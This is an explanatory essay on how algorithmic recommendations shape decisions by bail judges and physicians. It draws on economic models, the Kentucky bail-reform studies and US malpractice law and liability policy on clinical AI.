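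Economists usually treat advice as information, which a judge uses to revise her estimate of a defendant's risk before deciding. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) let advice change the judge's preferences as well as her beliefs. Their judge can err by detaining someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble, or by releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear. Either error can be worse for her if she makes it against the recommendation.

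Write D for the cost of a wrongful detention and R for the cost of a wrongful release, with d and r for the extra cost of making each mistake against advice. The judge releases a defendant if her estimate of the risk, after hearing the advice, is no higher than a threshold:

No advice: D / (D + R)

Advice to detain: D / (D + R + r)

Advice to release: (D + d) / (D + d + R)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a wrongful detention carries a loss of 1 and a wrongful release a loss of 4. At a 20% risk, the expected loss is 0.8 for both releasing (0.2 × 4) and detaining (0.8 × 1), so release is the better choice below 20%. The threshold moves if advice changes the loss from a wrongful release.

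| | Cost of a wrongful release | The judge releases below |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4 | 20% |
| Release goes against the advice | 5 | 17% |
| Release follows the advice | 3 | 25% |

A judge who puts a defendant's risk at 18% after considering the tool's advice would release him if risk were all that mattered. She detains him if the penalty for overriding advice raises her loss from a bad release to 5. The 25% threshold comes from the protection a judge gets by following advice. McLaughlin and Spiess leave this protection out of their model, where a mistake carries the same loss whether the judge followed advice or had none.

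They give two reasons why a mistake might be worse for a judge who has overridden the recommendation. One is that overriding can trigger an audit or a public backlash. The other is that the judge may treat the recommended decision as her reference point, and mind doing worse than it more than she enjoys doing better.

The reference point resembles a norm in Kahneman and Miller's sense, but norm theory makes a less definite prediction about behaviour. Emotional amplification should make a successful override feel especially good. In the example, if the judge gained an extra 0.25 from each release against advice that turned out well, her threshold would return to 20%, even if each bad outcome still cost her 5. The gain can be small because at a 20% risk good outcomes are four times as common as bad ones. If professionals both look forward to being proved right and dread being proved wrong,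 norm theory alone doesn't imply that they will override less.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when the cost of departing from a recommendation rises, judges follow it at least as often, and their decisions get no better for society and can get worse. Judges stop acting on information the algorithm lacks. The harm is greatest in hard cases, because a judge who is sure of the answer isn't worried about making a mistake. In extreme cases, giving judges any recommendation leads to worse decisions than giving them none.

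In the paper's simplest example, the judge sees one number between 0 and 1, the algorithm sees another, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to 1 or more. With the invented costs above, an unaided judge releases when her number is 0.2 or less. If the algorithm recommends detention whenever its own number is above 0.5, the information in that advice lowers her cut-off to 0.1. An extra cost of 1 for a bad release against the advice lowers it again, to about 0.083, and only this second drop is excessive compliance.

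If judges follow one recommendation too readily, the algorithm can be designed to give it less often. It can also give no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. The judge then learns that the case is borderline and can use her own knowledge without risking the extra cost of departing from a recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess find that even when judges read a recommendation into a risk score, withholding some scores can still improve decisions, although it discards useful information.

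The harm from excessive compliance depends on how good the prevented overrides would have been. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. Discouraging those judges from overriding the algorithm would therefore do little harm.

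### Which Kentucky defendants got a recommendation

In Kentucky, judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court pretrial officer describes the defendant and the alleged offence to a judge, who decides in a few minutes whether to require money for release. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 of these first decisions from between March 2011 and June 2013. She calls a decision lenient if the judge did not require money.

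Throughout that period, officers scored defendants with the same checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. The officers turned the total into a risk level and told the judge only the level.

The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 463* took effect in June 2011. It did not change the scoring but attached a recommendation to two of the three levels.

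| Points | Risk level | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Low | No recommendation | No money bail |
| 6–13 | Moderate | No recommendation | No money bail |
| 14–24 | High | No recommendation | No recommendation |

The recommendation called for leniency more often than judges were used to granting it. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been lenient in only 32% of cases before the law. Albright calculates that a recommendation designed to match existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The checklist did not require a cut-off of 14; the legislature chose it because it wanted fewer people in jail.

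### Separating the recommendation from the risk level

Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation, with high-risk cases, which did not. The share of lenient decisions in the first group rose about 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise in the second. She excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, so a change in who was arrested should not explain the rise.

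Albright then compared marginal cases, defendants with 13 points and those with 14. After the law, only those with 13 got the recommendation. They were also more likely to get lenient bail because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high", and because fewer of them had a prior felony conviction (about 40%, against 60% of those with 14). Both differences existed before the law, so she subtracted the earlier gap in lenient bail from the later one.

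| Drop in lenient decisions at the line | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges were lenient in 16% of cases with a score of 14, so an extra 6.2 points is a rise of about 40%.

This could still overstate the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have heard the label "moderate" for the first time. Comparing cases on either side of the line between low and moderate risk isolates the label's effect, because the recommendation was the same for both. That effect was 80% as large before the law as afterwards (7.9/9.9), which suggests that judges had already been using risk levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other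 20%, Albright puts the effect of the recommendation at between 4.6 and 6.2 points, a rise of 30 to 40%.

The lower figure depends heavily on the 80%. *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, an article in the *Kentucky Law Journal*, reports that many judges had chosen not to use the tool before 2011. That is consistent with the 80%, since the remaining fifth of cases could involve many judges. But if judges had used the risk level in only half of cases, the same calculation would put the lower figure at about zero. The estimate also relies on less than three months of records from before the law.

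Albright's other check doesn't rely on the 80% figure. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points, meaning no earlier convictions, no missed court dates and no pending case. A judge could tell they were low-risk without hearing the label. The share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. It is hard to see what a judge could have learned about these defendants from the recommendation.

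For marginal defendants, the recommendation may have given judges new information. A rating of "moderate" places a defendant above "low" but doesn't give a probability. A judge who had taken it to mean a one-in-three chance of trouble might have reconsidered after learning that the legislature thought moderate-risk defendants were safe to release.

### Why release might have become less costly

Albright argues that the recommendation made a visible mistake less damaging to judges. Everyone can see the error when a judge releases someone who is then arrested for a violent crime, but when a defendant is held because he can't pay bail, nobody finds out whether he would have behaved. So judges have a reason to be harsh, and a recommendation to release gives them a defense. Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".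 Albright makes the broader claim that recommendations change the cost of certain decisions in the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, but doesn't say there that liability is the reason.

This result concerns the protection judges get from following a recommendation. The experiment reveals little about any penalty for a failed override, because overriding meant requiring money bail, and the harm from wrongly requiring it rarely comes to light. Norm theory could still explain the protection, since "if only the judge had required money" may come less easily to mind when release was the recommended course.

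If norm theory explains this, however, the norm can't have been descriptive. Even after the rise, judges required money in about half of low- and moderate-risk cases. The American Constitution Society (2018) reported that the median Kentucky judge overruled the default about two-thirds of the time. Judges who overrode the recommendation were doing what they and their colleagues had done for years and often still did. The recommendation changed decisions anyway, so it must have worked as a rule, as protection from blame, or in some other way that doesn't depend on what judges usually do.

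The law also had less effect on whether defendants were released than on whether they were asked for money. According to the American Constitution Society, the share of defendants released before trial rose from 63% to 67% after the change. The two effects could differ in size if many defendants had already been able to pay.

### Reasons, effort and the force of law

Judges in Kentucky had to give a reason if they overrode the recommendation, but not if they followed it. Jones and colleagues found that this kind of rule increases agreement with a decision aid. Albright reports that in practice a judge only had to say a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk". That takes almost no effort, but it puts the judge on record as having rejected the advice. Kentucky introduced the recommendation and the requirement to give a reason together, so Albright's estimate includes the effect of both.

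In certain drug cases, the same 2011 act also required a court that refused release to explain why in a written order (Justia, 2011). If having to write reasons discourages overrides, leniency should have risen more in those cases. But the act also gave those defendants a stronger claim to release, so a larger rise might not be due to the written-order requirement.

A bill before the Kentucky General Assembly (2015) would have required written findings with reasons specific to the defendant. The version of the main bail statute in force in January 2025, which FindLaw reproduces, doesn't contain that wording. That version gives defendants a $100 credit towards their bail for each day in jail, and a judge must give written reasons only for refusing to release someone through that credit.

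A more serious alternative to Albright's explanation is that judges were obeying the law. She calls the 2011 rule a recommendation, but the statute in Justia's *Pretrial release and bail options* provides that if a defendant poses a low risk, the court "shall order" release on a promise to return or on a bond that needs no payment up front. Judges could still decide that a defendant was riskier than the checklist suggested. But a judge who accepted that a defendant was low-risk and still required money up front was arguably breaking the law.

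Kentucky's public defenders saw it that way. When the law took effect, Preston (2011) warned that courts that didn't change their detention practices would mostly be breaking or bending the new rules, and told defence lawyers to appeal often. A judge might therefore have become more lenient to avoid being overturned on appeal, or because she thought judges should do as the legislature says. Neither motive requires her to think about what would happen if a release went wrong.

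The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the law's initial effect had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that nobody oversaw how judges used the scores or penalized judges for ignoring them. If judges had complied because they feared correction, they might have stopped once none came. The effect should have lasted longer if they had complied to protect themselves from blame, since they could point to the legislature's recommendation as easily in 2016 as in 2011. But Kentucky replaced the checklist with a different tool in July 2013, so the effect may have faded for reasons unrelated to either motive.

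A single cost of departing also can't explain which recommendations judges overrode. The Intercept describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and require money bail when the defendant was Black. The researcher Megan Stevenson explained that judges had taken "moderate" to mean low risk for white defendants and higher risk for Black defendants.

### Elections and miscalculated sentences

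If fear of blame makes judges follow advice, they should follow it more when blame would hurt them more. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found this pattern around judicial elections. Judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate soon afterwards, while misconduct by defendants barely changed.

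This is the best evidence from real decisions that overriding a recommendation carries a penalty. A judge who releases a high-risk defendant against advice risks the kind of mistake that voters hear about. The timing also suggests that blame matters more here than regret, since a judge's private regret over a bad release shouldn't depend on how close the election is. But judges may become harsher towards dangerous-looking defendants before an election whether or not an algorithm has recommended detention. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare similar defendants on either side of the tool's cut-off, as Albright did.

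Albright also cites a finding that doesn't involve recommendations. Judges set harsher bail after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, which also suggests that judges respond to the consequences of a visible error.

Other natural experiments show that official advice changes decisions, but they don't show why. Albright describes a study by David Hausman which found that release rates fell by 50% when US immigration authorities removed release recommendations from their risk tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so either change could have caused the fall.

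Albright also describes research on sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence based on a calculation that officials sometimes get wrong. Recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences. An arithmetical mistake contains no information about the offender, so in one respect this research separates advice from information better than the Kentucky study does. But the judges presumably didn't know about the mistakes, and may have taken the figure as a sign of how serious the case was.

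A state can also take the decision away from judges. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, studied a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. The programme cut their total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and rearrests rose by 0.7 points, an increase that could be due to chance. No judge has to answer for an automatic release, so a state that mainly wants fewer people in jail may do better with such a programme than with advice that judges are free to reject.

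Court records can also mislead about whose judgment a decision reflects. Riley (2024), who interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work across eight US jurisdictions, notes that pretrial officers can override the risk assessment too. A judge who appears to follow the algorithm may be following an officer who disagreed with it.

### Several motives, one threshold

In the invented example, a judge normally releases defendants whose risk is below 20%. If her loss from a bad release is 3 instead of 4 when the algorithm recommended release, she releases those whose risk is below 25%. Each of the following changes would also produce a 25% threshold.

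| What a recommendation to release might change | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| Others share the blame for a wrongful release | Its cost falls from 4 to 3 |
| The judge minds a wrongful detention more | Its cost rises from 1 to 1.33 |
| The judge has to justify any detention | Every detention costs an extra 0.25 |
| The judge thinks defendants are safer than she had assumed | She lowers each estimate of risk by a fifth |

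Someone who saw only the judge's decisions could not tell these explanations apart. The judge could give more weight to avoiding a wrongful detention for two reasons. She may expect to regret a mistake made against advice, or she may have concluded from the recommendation that jailing people before trial does more harm than she had thought. *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?* (Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale, 2019) similarly proposes that advice to people choosing drug insurance can change what they believe about a plan's features or how they value those features.

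Some of these explanations make different predictions when the stakes vary. Suppose both mistakes become twice as bad, at 2 and 8, while having to justify a detention still counts for 0.25. The threshold then falls from 25% to 22.5%, because the trouble of giving a reason matters less in a serious case. If the recommendation instead makes a wrongful release count for a quarter less, the threshold stays at 25%. So if judges were mainly avoiding having to explain themselves, the recommendation should have had less effect in serious cases, after adjusting for differences in risk.

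Choices can therefore reveal that departing from advice has a cost, and sometimes narrow down the kind of cost, but they can't show whether counterfactual thoughts produce it. A judge who expects voters to think "if only she had listened to the algorithm" will make the same decision as one who expects them to be angry at any judge who ignores official advice.

An experiment with real judges could get closer to the answer. Researchers could privately tell some judges how the defendants they had released against the tool's advice later behaved. The risk of public blame would stay the same, but the judges would have more to regret. A comparison group could receive the same kind of report about other judges' defendants, and would learn as much about the tool's accuracy. If the judges who learned about their own cases became more reluctant to override the tool, anticipated regret would be a likely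 reason. The researchers would still have to ask the judges what they had imagined to find out whether "if only" thoughts caused the regret.

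## Whether law and professional rules treat the recommendation as the standard

Kentucky's legislature wrote its recommendation to release into a statute, so a judge who ignored it was arguably breaking the law. A radiologist's duty to a patient comes mostly from negligence law, which predates AI. A patient who sues has to prove that the radiologist fell below the standard of care and that this caused the injury. Whether it was wrong to override the AI therefore depends on who sets that standard and what they think a radiologist should do when the AI flags something.

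### Custom and reasonableness

In most negligence cases, a defendant who followed usual industry practice can still lose. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic explanation in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs that lost their barges in a storm and had no working radios to pick up weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

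Doctors have had more protection. *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law* (Peters, 2002) explains that US courts since the late nineteenth century have let medical custom define a doctor's standard of care, which turns a descriptive norm into a prescriptive one. The jury decides only whether the doctor followed custom, not whether the custom is good enough.

Many states have since moved away from equating reasonable care with professional custom. By Peters's count, courts in eleven states and the District of Columbia had expressly refused to do so by 2002. Another nine states, including Kentucky, had adopted a "reasonable physician" test without discussing custom. Under that test, jurors hear evidence about custom but decide for themselves, with help from experts, what a reasonable physician would have done. In the best-known case, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Washington Supreme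 Court held eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people her age.

Under the custom standard, an algorithm's advice matters only once doctors have a settled way of dealing with it. If nearly all radiologists report a bleed whenever the software flags one, an expert can testify that overriding a flag breaks with custom. But the custom might instead be to look again at the flagged area and report whatever the radiologist sees, in which case a radiologist who looked again and still saw nothing would have complied. Widespread use of the software doesn't show which of these customs exists.

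Under the reasonableness standard, jurors don't have to wait for a custom to form. Hand later suggested, in a 1947 case, that someone is negligent for leaving out a precaution if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

As a hypothetical example, suppose a radiologist has read a flagged scan and seen no bleed, but there is still a 5% chance of one. Missing it would cause a loss of $1 million. A second look costs $100 and would catch half of the bleeds missed the first time, so it prevents an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $25,000. Skipping it looks negligent because that loss is much larger than $100.

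Suppose that wrongly reporting a bleed would deny a stroke patient a drug and cause a loss of $200,000. Reporting a bleed based only on the AI's flag has an expected loss of 0.95 × $200,000 = $190,000, compared with 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000 for clearing the scan. On these numbers, the radiologist should look at the scan again and override the flag if she still sees nothing.

Jurors seldom see this formula, and they set the standard after learning that the patient came to harm. Peters lists hindsight bias among the risks of letting them do so. Once they knew about the loss, Kadous's mock jurors thought an auditor should do more work. Where custom sets the standard, expert evidence gives jurors a fixed benchmark for the doctor's conduct, so the penalty for overriding may be larger in states that use the reasonableness test instead. Researchers could test this in a mock trial by giving some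 jurors the custom instruction and others the reasonableness instruction.

### When the AI recommends unusual care

In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out what existing malpractice law would probably mean for a physician who uses an AI adviser. They considered eight scenarios, in which the AI recommends standard or nonstandard care, its advice is right or wrong, and the physician follows or rejects it. In four of them the physician makes the right choice, and there is no injury or liability. The other four end in an injury.

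| The AI's advice | Right or wrong | The physician | Probable legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Rejects it | Liable |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows it | Not liable |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Rejects it | Not liable |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Follows it | Liable |

In Price, Gerke and Cohen's analysis, a physician is liable whenever an injured patient received nonstandard care, whatever the AI recommended, so there is no separate legal penalty for overriding the AI and no separate protection for following it. They concluded that physicians would be safest using AI to confirm their decisions and keeping to standard care when it recommends something else.

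In the chemotherapy experiment by Tobia and colleagues, however, going against the AI lowered lay participants' ratings more than going against the standard dose did. Price, Gerke and Cohen took this as a sign that AI may already be closer to the standard of care than they had thought, at least for jurors.

But many such cases would never reach a jury, because a judge can decide for the physician without a trial if nobody can seriously dispute that she gave standard care. The physician who rejected the unusual dose and gave the normal one would probably win this way, although participants rated that decision the second-least reasonable of the four. A physician may also have a defence if a respectable minority of the profession practises as she did. Doctors who work in the older way could rely on that defence for some time after most hospitals have adopted an AI tool, even if jurors found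 their practice odd.

The scenarios suit treatments better than scans, because the dose for ovarian cancer is standard but whether a particular scan shows a bleed is a matter of judgment. Experts would have to say whether a competent radiologist could have missed the bleed, and they may well disagree. The AI's flag then matters as evidence that the bleed was visible. Jurors' attitudes to AI are likely to matter most in such disputes, because the judge has no clear standard for ending the case early.

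Norm theory predicts that an override which turns out well will earn extra credit. Malpractice cases can't test this, because a patient who wasn't harmed has no negligence claim, so court records will contain hardly any successful overrides.

### Few cases to go on

Bettelheim reported that precedents were still scarce in November 2026. *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (KevinMD, 2026) reports that Richard Anderson had seen almost no lawsuits related to AI by June. Anderson runs The Doctors Company, the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, so he should be among the first to notice a wave of claims.

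Anderson also warned that a physician who follows an AI's recommendation to depart from the current standard of care may be in legal jeopardy, as the last row of the table implies. Bernstein and his colleagues worry about the legal risk to radiologists who disagree with AI. Both warnings can be right, because Anderson's concerns unusual care that an AI recommended, while the radiology experiments concern findings that an AI caught and a doctor missed.

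When AI contributes to an injury, the doctor is easier to sue. In Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), Anderson says that suits against doctors and hospitals are well established in law, but that there is hardly any precedent for holding an AI system responsible for its mistakes. Contracts can also protect developers. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful-death case in Alabama in which the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities avoided liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors.

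A licence between a developer and its customer doesn't set the standard of care that a doctor owes a patient. But a developer whose licence insists that the doctor has the final say is hardly offering its output as a rule to obey. A plaintiff who argues that the doctor should have followed the tool would have to explain why that term doesn't weaken the argument. Other developers may find it harder to avoid liability. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

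In a 2025 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, which Bettelheim quotes, Johns Hopkins researchers suggest that doctors attract so much of the blame because people think the human operator controls the technology, so "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator". They noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

This claim about who gets blamed doesn't predict a penalty for overriding. If people think the physician is in control, they can blame her for accepting bad advice as readily as for rejecting good advice. The claim does suggest that following an AI will protect her less than she might hope. That fits the radiology experiments, where the protection was small and uncertain when jurors knew nothing about error rates.

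### A legal shield for doctors who use AI

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move some of this liability away from physicians. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes an AMA issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations separate responsibilities for preventing harm. The AMA argues that doctors shouldn't have to act as the safeguard between patients and an AI system when so much of its design and use is outside their control. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the same framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which make one party to a contract cover the other's losses.

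In November 2026 the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended when those products injure patients. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors that require a particular product to be responsible for any harmful errors that result. Bettelheim's account of the policy doesn't mention physicians who override AI.

A radiologist who wrongly cleared a flagged scan could say that she used the tool as intended. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* noted in 2024 that many AI devices are for screening or triage. A triage flag is meant to get a scan read sooner, so if she read it promptly and disagreed, she used the tool as intended. But the AI was right, so it is hard to argue that an AI product injured the patient. The same difficulty arises if her hospital required her to use the tool,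 because the harmful error was hers.

A shield that covers only mistaken following would therefore give doctors a new reason to follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor expects a lawsuit over either kind of mistake to cost her 4, and leave aside her concern for the patient. She would override the AI whenever she thought it more likely to be wrong than right. If a shield cuts the cost of wrongly following to 2, and p is her estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong, she overrides only when

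2p > 4(1 − p), or p > 2/3.

A doctor who was 60% sure that the AI was wrong would now follow it anyway. McLaughlin and Spiess warned that professionals may comply too often when departing from advice becomes riskier for them, and making compliance less risky for them has a similar effect.

The AMA has a fair argument for the shield. An AI system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to check what went into it. Punishing her for that mistake would do little to make the next patient safer. Extending the shield to careful overrides would remove the incentive to follow the recommendation, but it could leave some injured patients with no one to sue. After a wrong recommendation they could still sue the vendor, but after a failed override the doctor may be the only person at fault.

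### Having to answer for an override

A hospital might, on its own, require a written reason or a senior colleague's approval for each override. One hospital's policy wouldn't set the standard of care by itself, because it is not the custom of the profession, but a plaintiff's lawyer could present a breach of it as evidence of carelessness. The judges in Jennings and colleagues' study relied on an audit firm's internal guidance in much this way.

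Fear of litigation could also lead doctors to explain only their disagreements with an AI, even without a policy requiring it. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk*, an article for physicians, lists questions that may come up in a malpractice defence, including "Did they override it, and why?" and whether the clinician documented independent reasoning. The second question is just as relevant to a doctor who followed the AI, but doctors who prepare only for the first will explain only their disagreements. Jones and colleagues found that a rule requiring explanations only for disagreements increased agreement with a decision aid, and Kentucky's judges worked under such a rule.

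Some doctors also worry about pressure from insurers. The Kentucky Medical Association's *Artificial Intelligence Liability* (2026), a resolution that members proposed, concerns insurers that use algorithms to dictate which care is medically necessary or to decide which doctors get administrative benefits. One such benefit is "gold-carding", which typically lets doctors with a good approval record treat patients without first getting the insurer's permission. If an insurer made gold-card status depend on agreement with its algorithm, a doctor who overrode it would have to spend time getting permission for later patients, even if the override was right. The resolution shows that some doctors fear this arrangement, but not that insurers have adopted it.

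### Duties to use independent judgment

The same resolution states that physicians shall not be required to follow automated clinical pathways or be limited by them. A companion proposal, the Kentucky Medical Association's *Augmented Intelligence in Medical Practice* (2026), would leave the treating physician with "ultimate authority over all AI-generated recommendations". Nationally, in June 2026, the AMA adopted policies that treat AI as an assistive tool under physicians' oversight, not as an autonomous decision-maker. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes another AMA policy, which calls for doctors to direct how AI tools are used in their patients' care.

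*Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that the AMA and five specialty societies objected to casting AI as smarter than physicians, a day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions. These groups have an obvious interest in keeping doctors in charge, and their policies aren't law, but an expert witness could cite the policies as evidence of what the profession expects. Jurors also hear from people who think more highly of AI, and a juror who remembers the health secretary's praise may expect a doctor to follow the AI's advice despite the AMA's position.

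The AMA's two positions are also in tension. If doctors have the final say over every recommendation, a plaintiff can argue that they should be held responsible for every decision. The AMA can reply that a doctor may control the decision without controlling the data or the design behind the advice. That reply defends a doctor who followed a faulty recommendation, but not one who rejected a sound one.

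Federal regulators have gone beyond professional guidance. The AMA reported in 2024 that the health department's Office for Civil Rights had finalized a rule against discrimination by clinical algorithms. The rule requires physicians, hospitals and others to make "reasonable efforts" to identify such discrimination and reduce the harm. If a tool underestimates how ill patients of one racial group are, a doctor who accepts all its recommendations without checking would struggle to show that she had made any effort. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed new liability for physicians.

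Plaintiffs have already sued over decisions that they say relied too heavily on an algorithm. The AMA describes two class actions from 2023 against the insurers UnitedHealthcare and Humana. The plaintiffs allege that the companies used a model to deny care to elderly and disabled patients despite knowing that 90% of its denials were faulty. The AMA also cites ProPublica's report that Cigna had used automated tools to deny 300,000 claims in two months, with an average of 1.2 seconds of review for each. These are allegations about insurers, and a court might judge a treating doctor differently. But in such a dispute, following the recommendation is no defence for the person who signed off on it, because the complaint is that nobody exercised any judgment.

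Malpractice doctrine and the physicians' groups both favour independent judgment over a duty to follow AI. So when participants in the mock-jury experiments penalized a radiologist for overriding a flag, they weren't enforcing an established legal rule that radiologists must agree with AI. They may have believed such a rule existed, made up their own, or responded to the flag only as evidence.

If jurors learn that doctors must form their own view, they could come to see blind compliance as the exceptional act. If a doctor then accepted a wrong recommendation without checking it, jurors would easily imagine that she had checked it, and norm theory would predict that they would blame her more than a doctor who had examined the case carefully and overridden the tool. A doctor who checks the advice and accepts it has still fulfilled her duty, even if she and the AI both turn out to be wrong.

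A doctor who checks the AI's recommendation and agrees with it will often be difficult to tell apart from one who never checked. Unless she wrote down her reasons, the file shows only that she and the AI agreed. If a doctor overrides the AI and turns out to be wrong, the file shows that she rejected a correct warning. So even where the law requires independent judgment, failing to exercise it may be harder to prove than failing to follow the advice.
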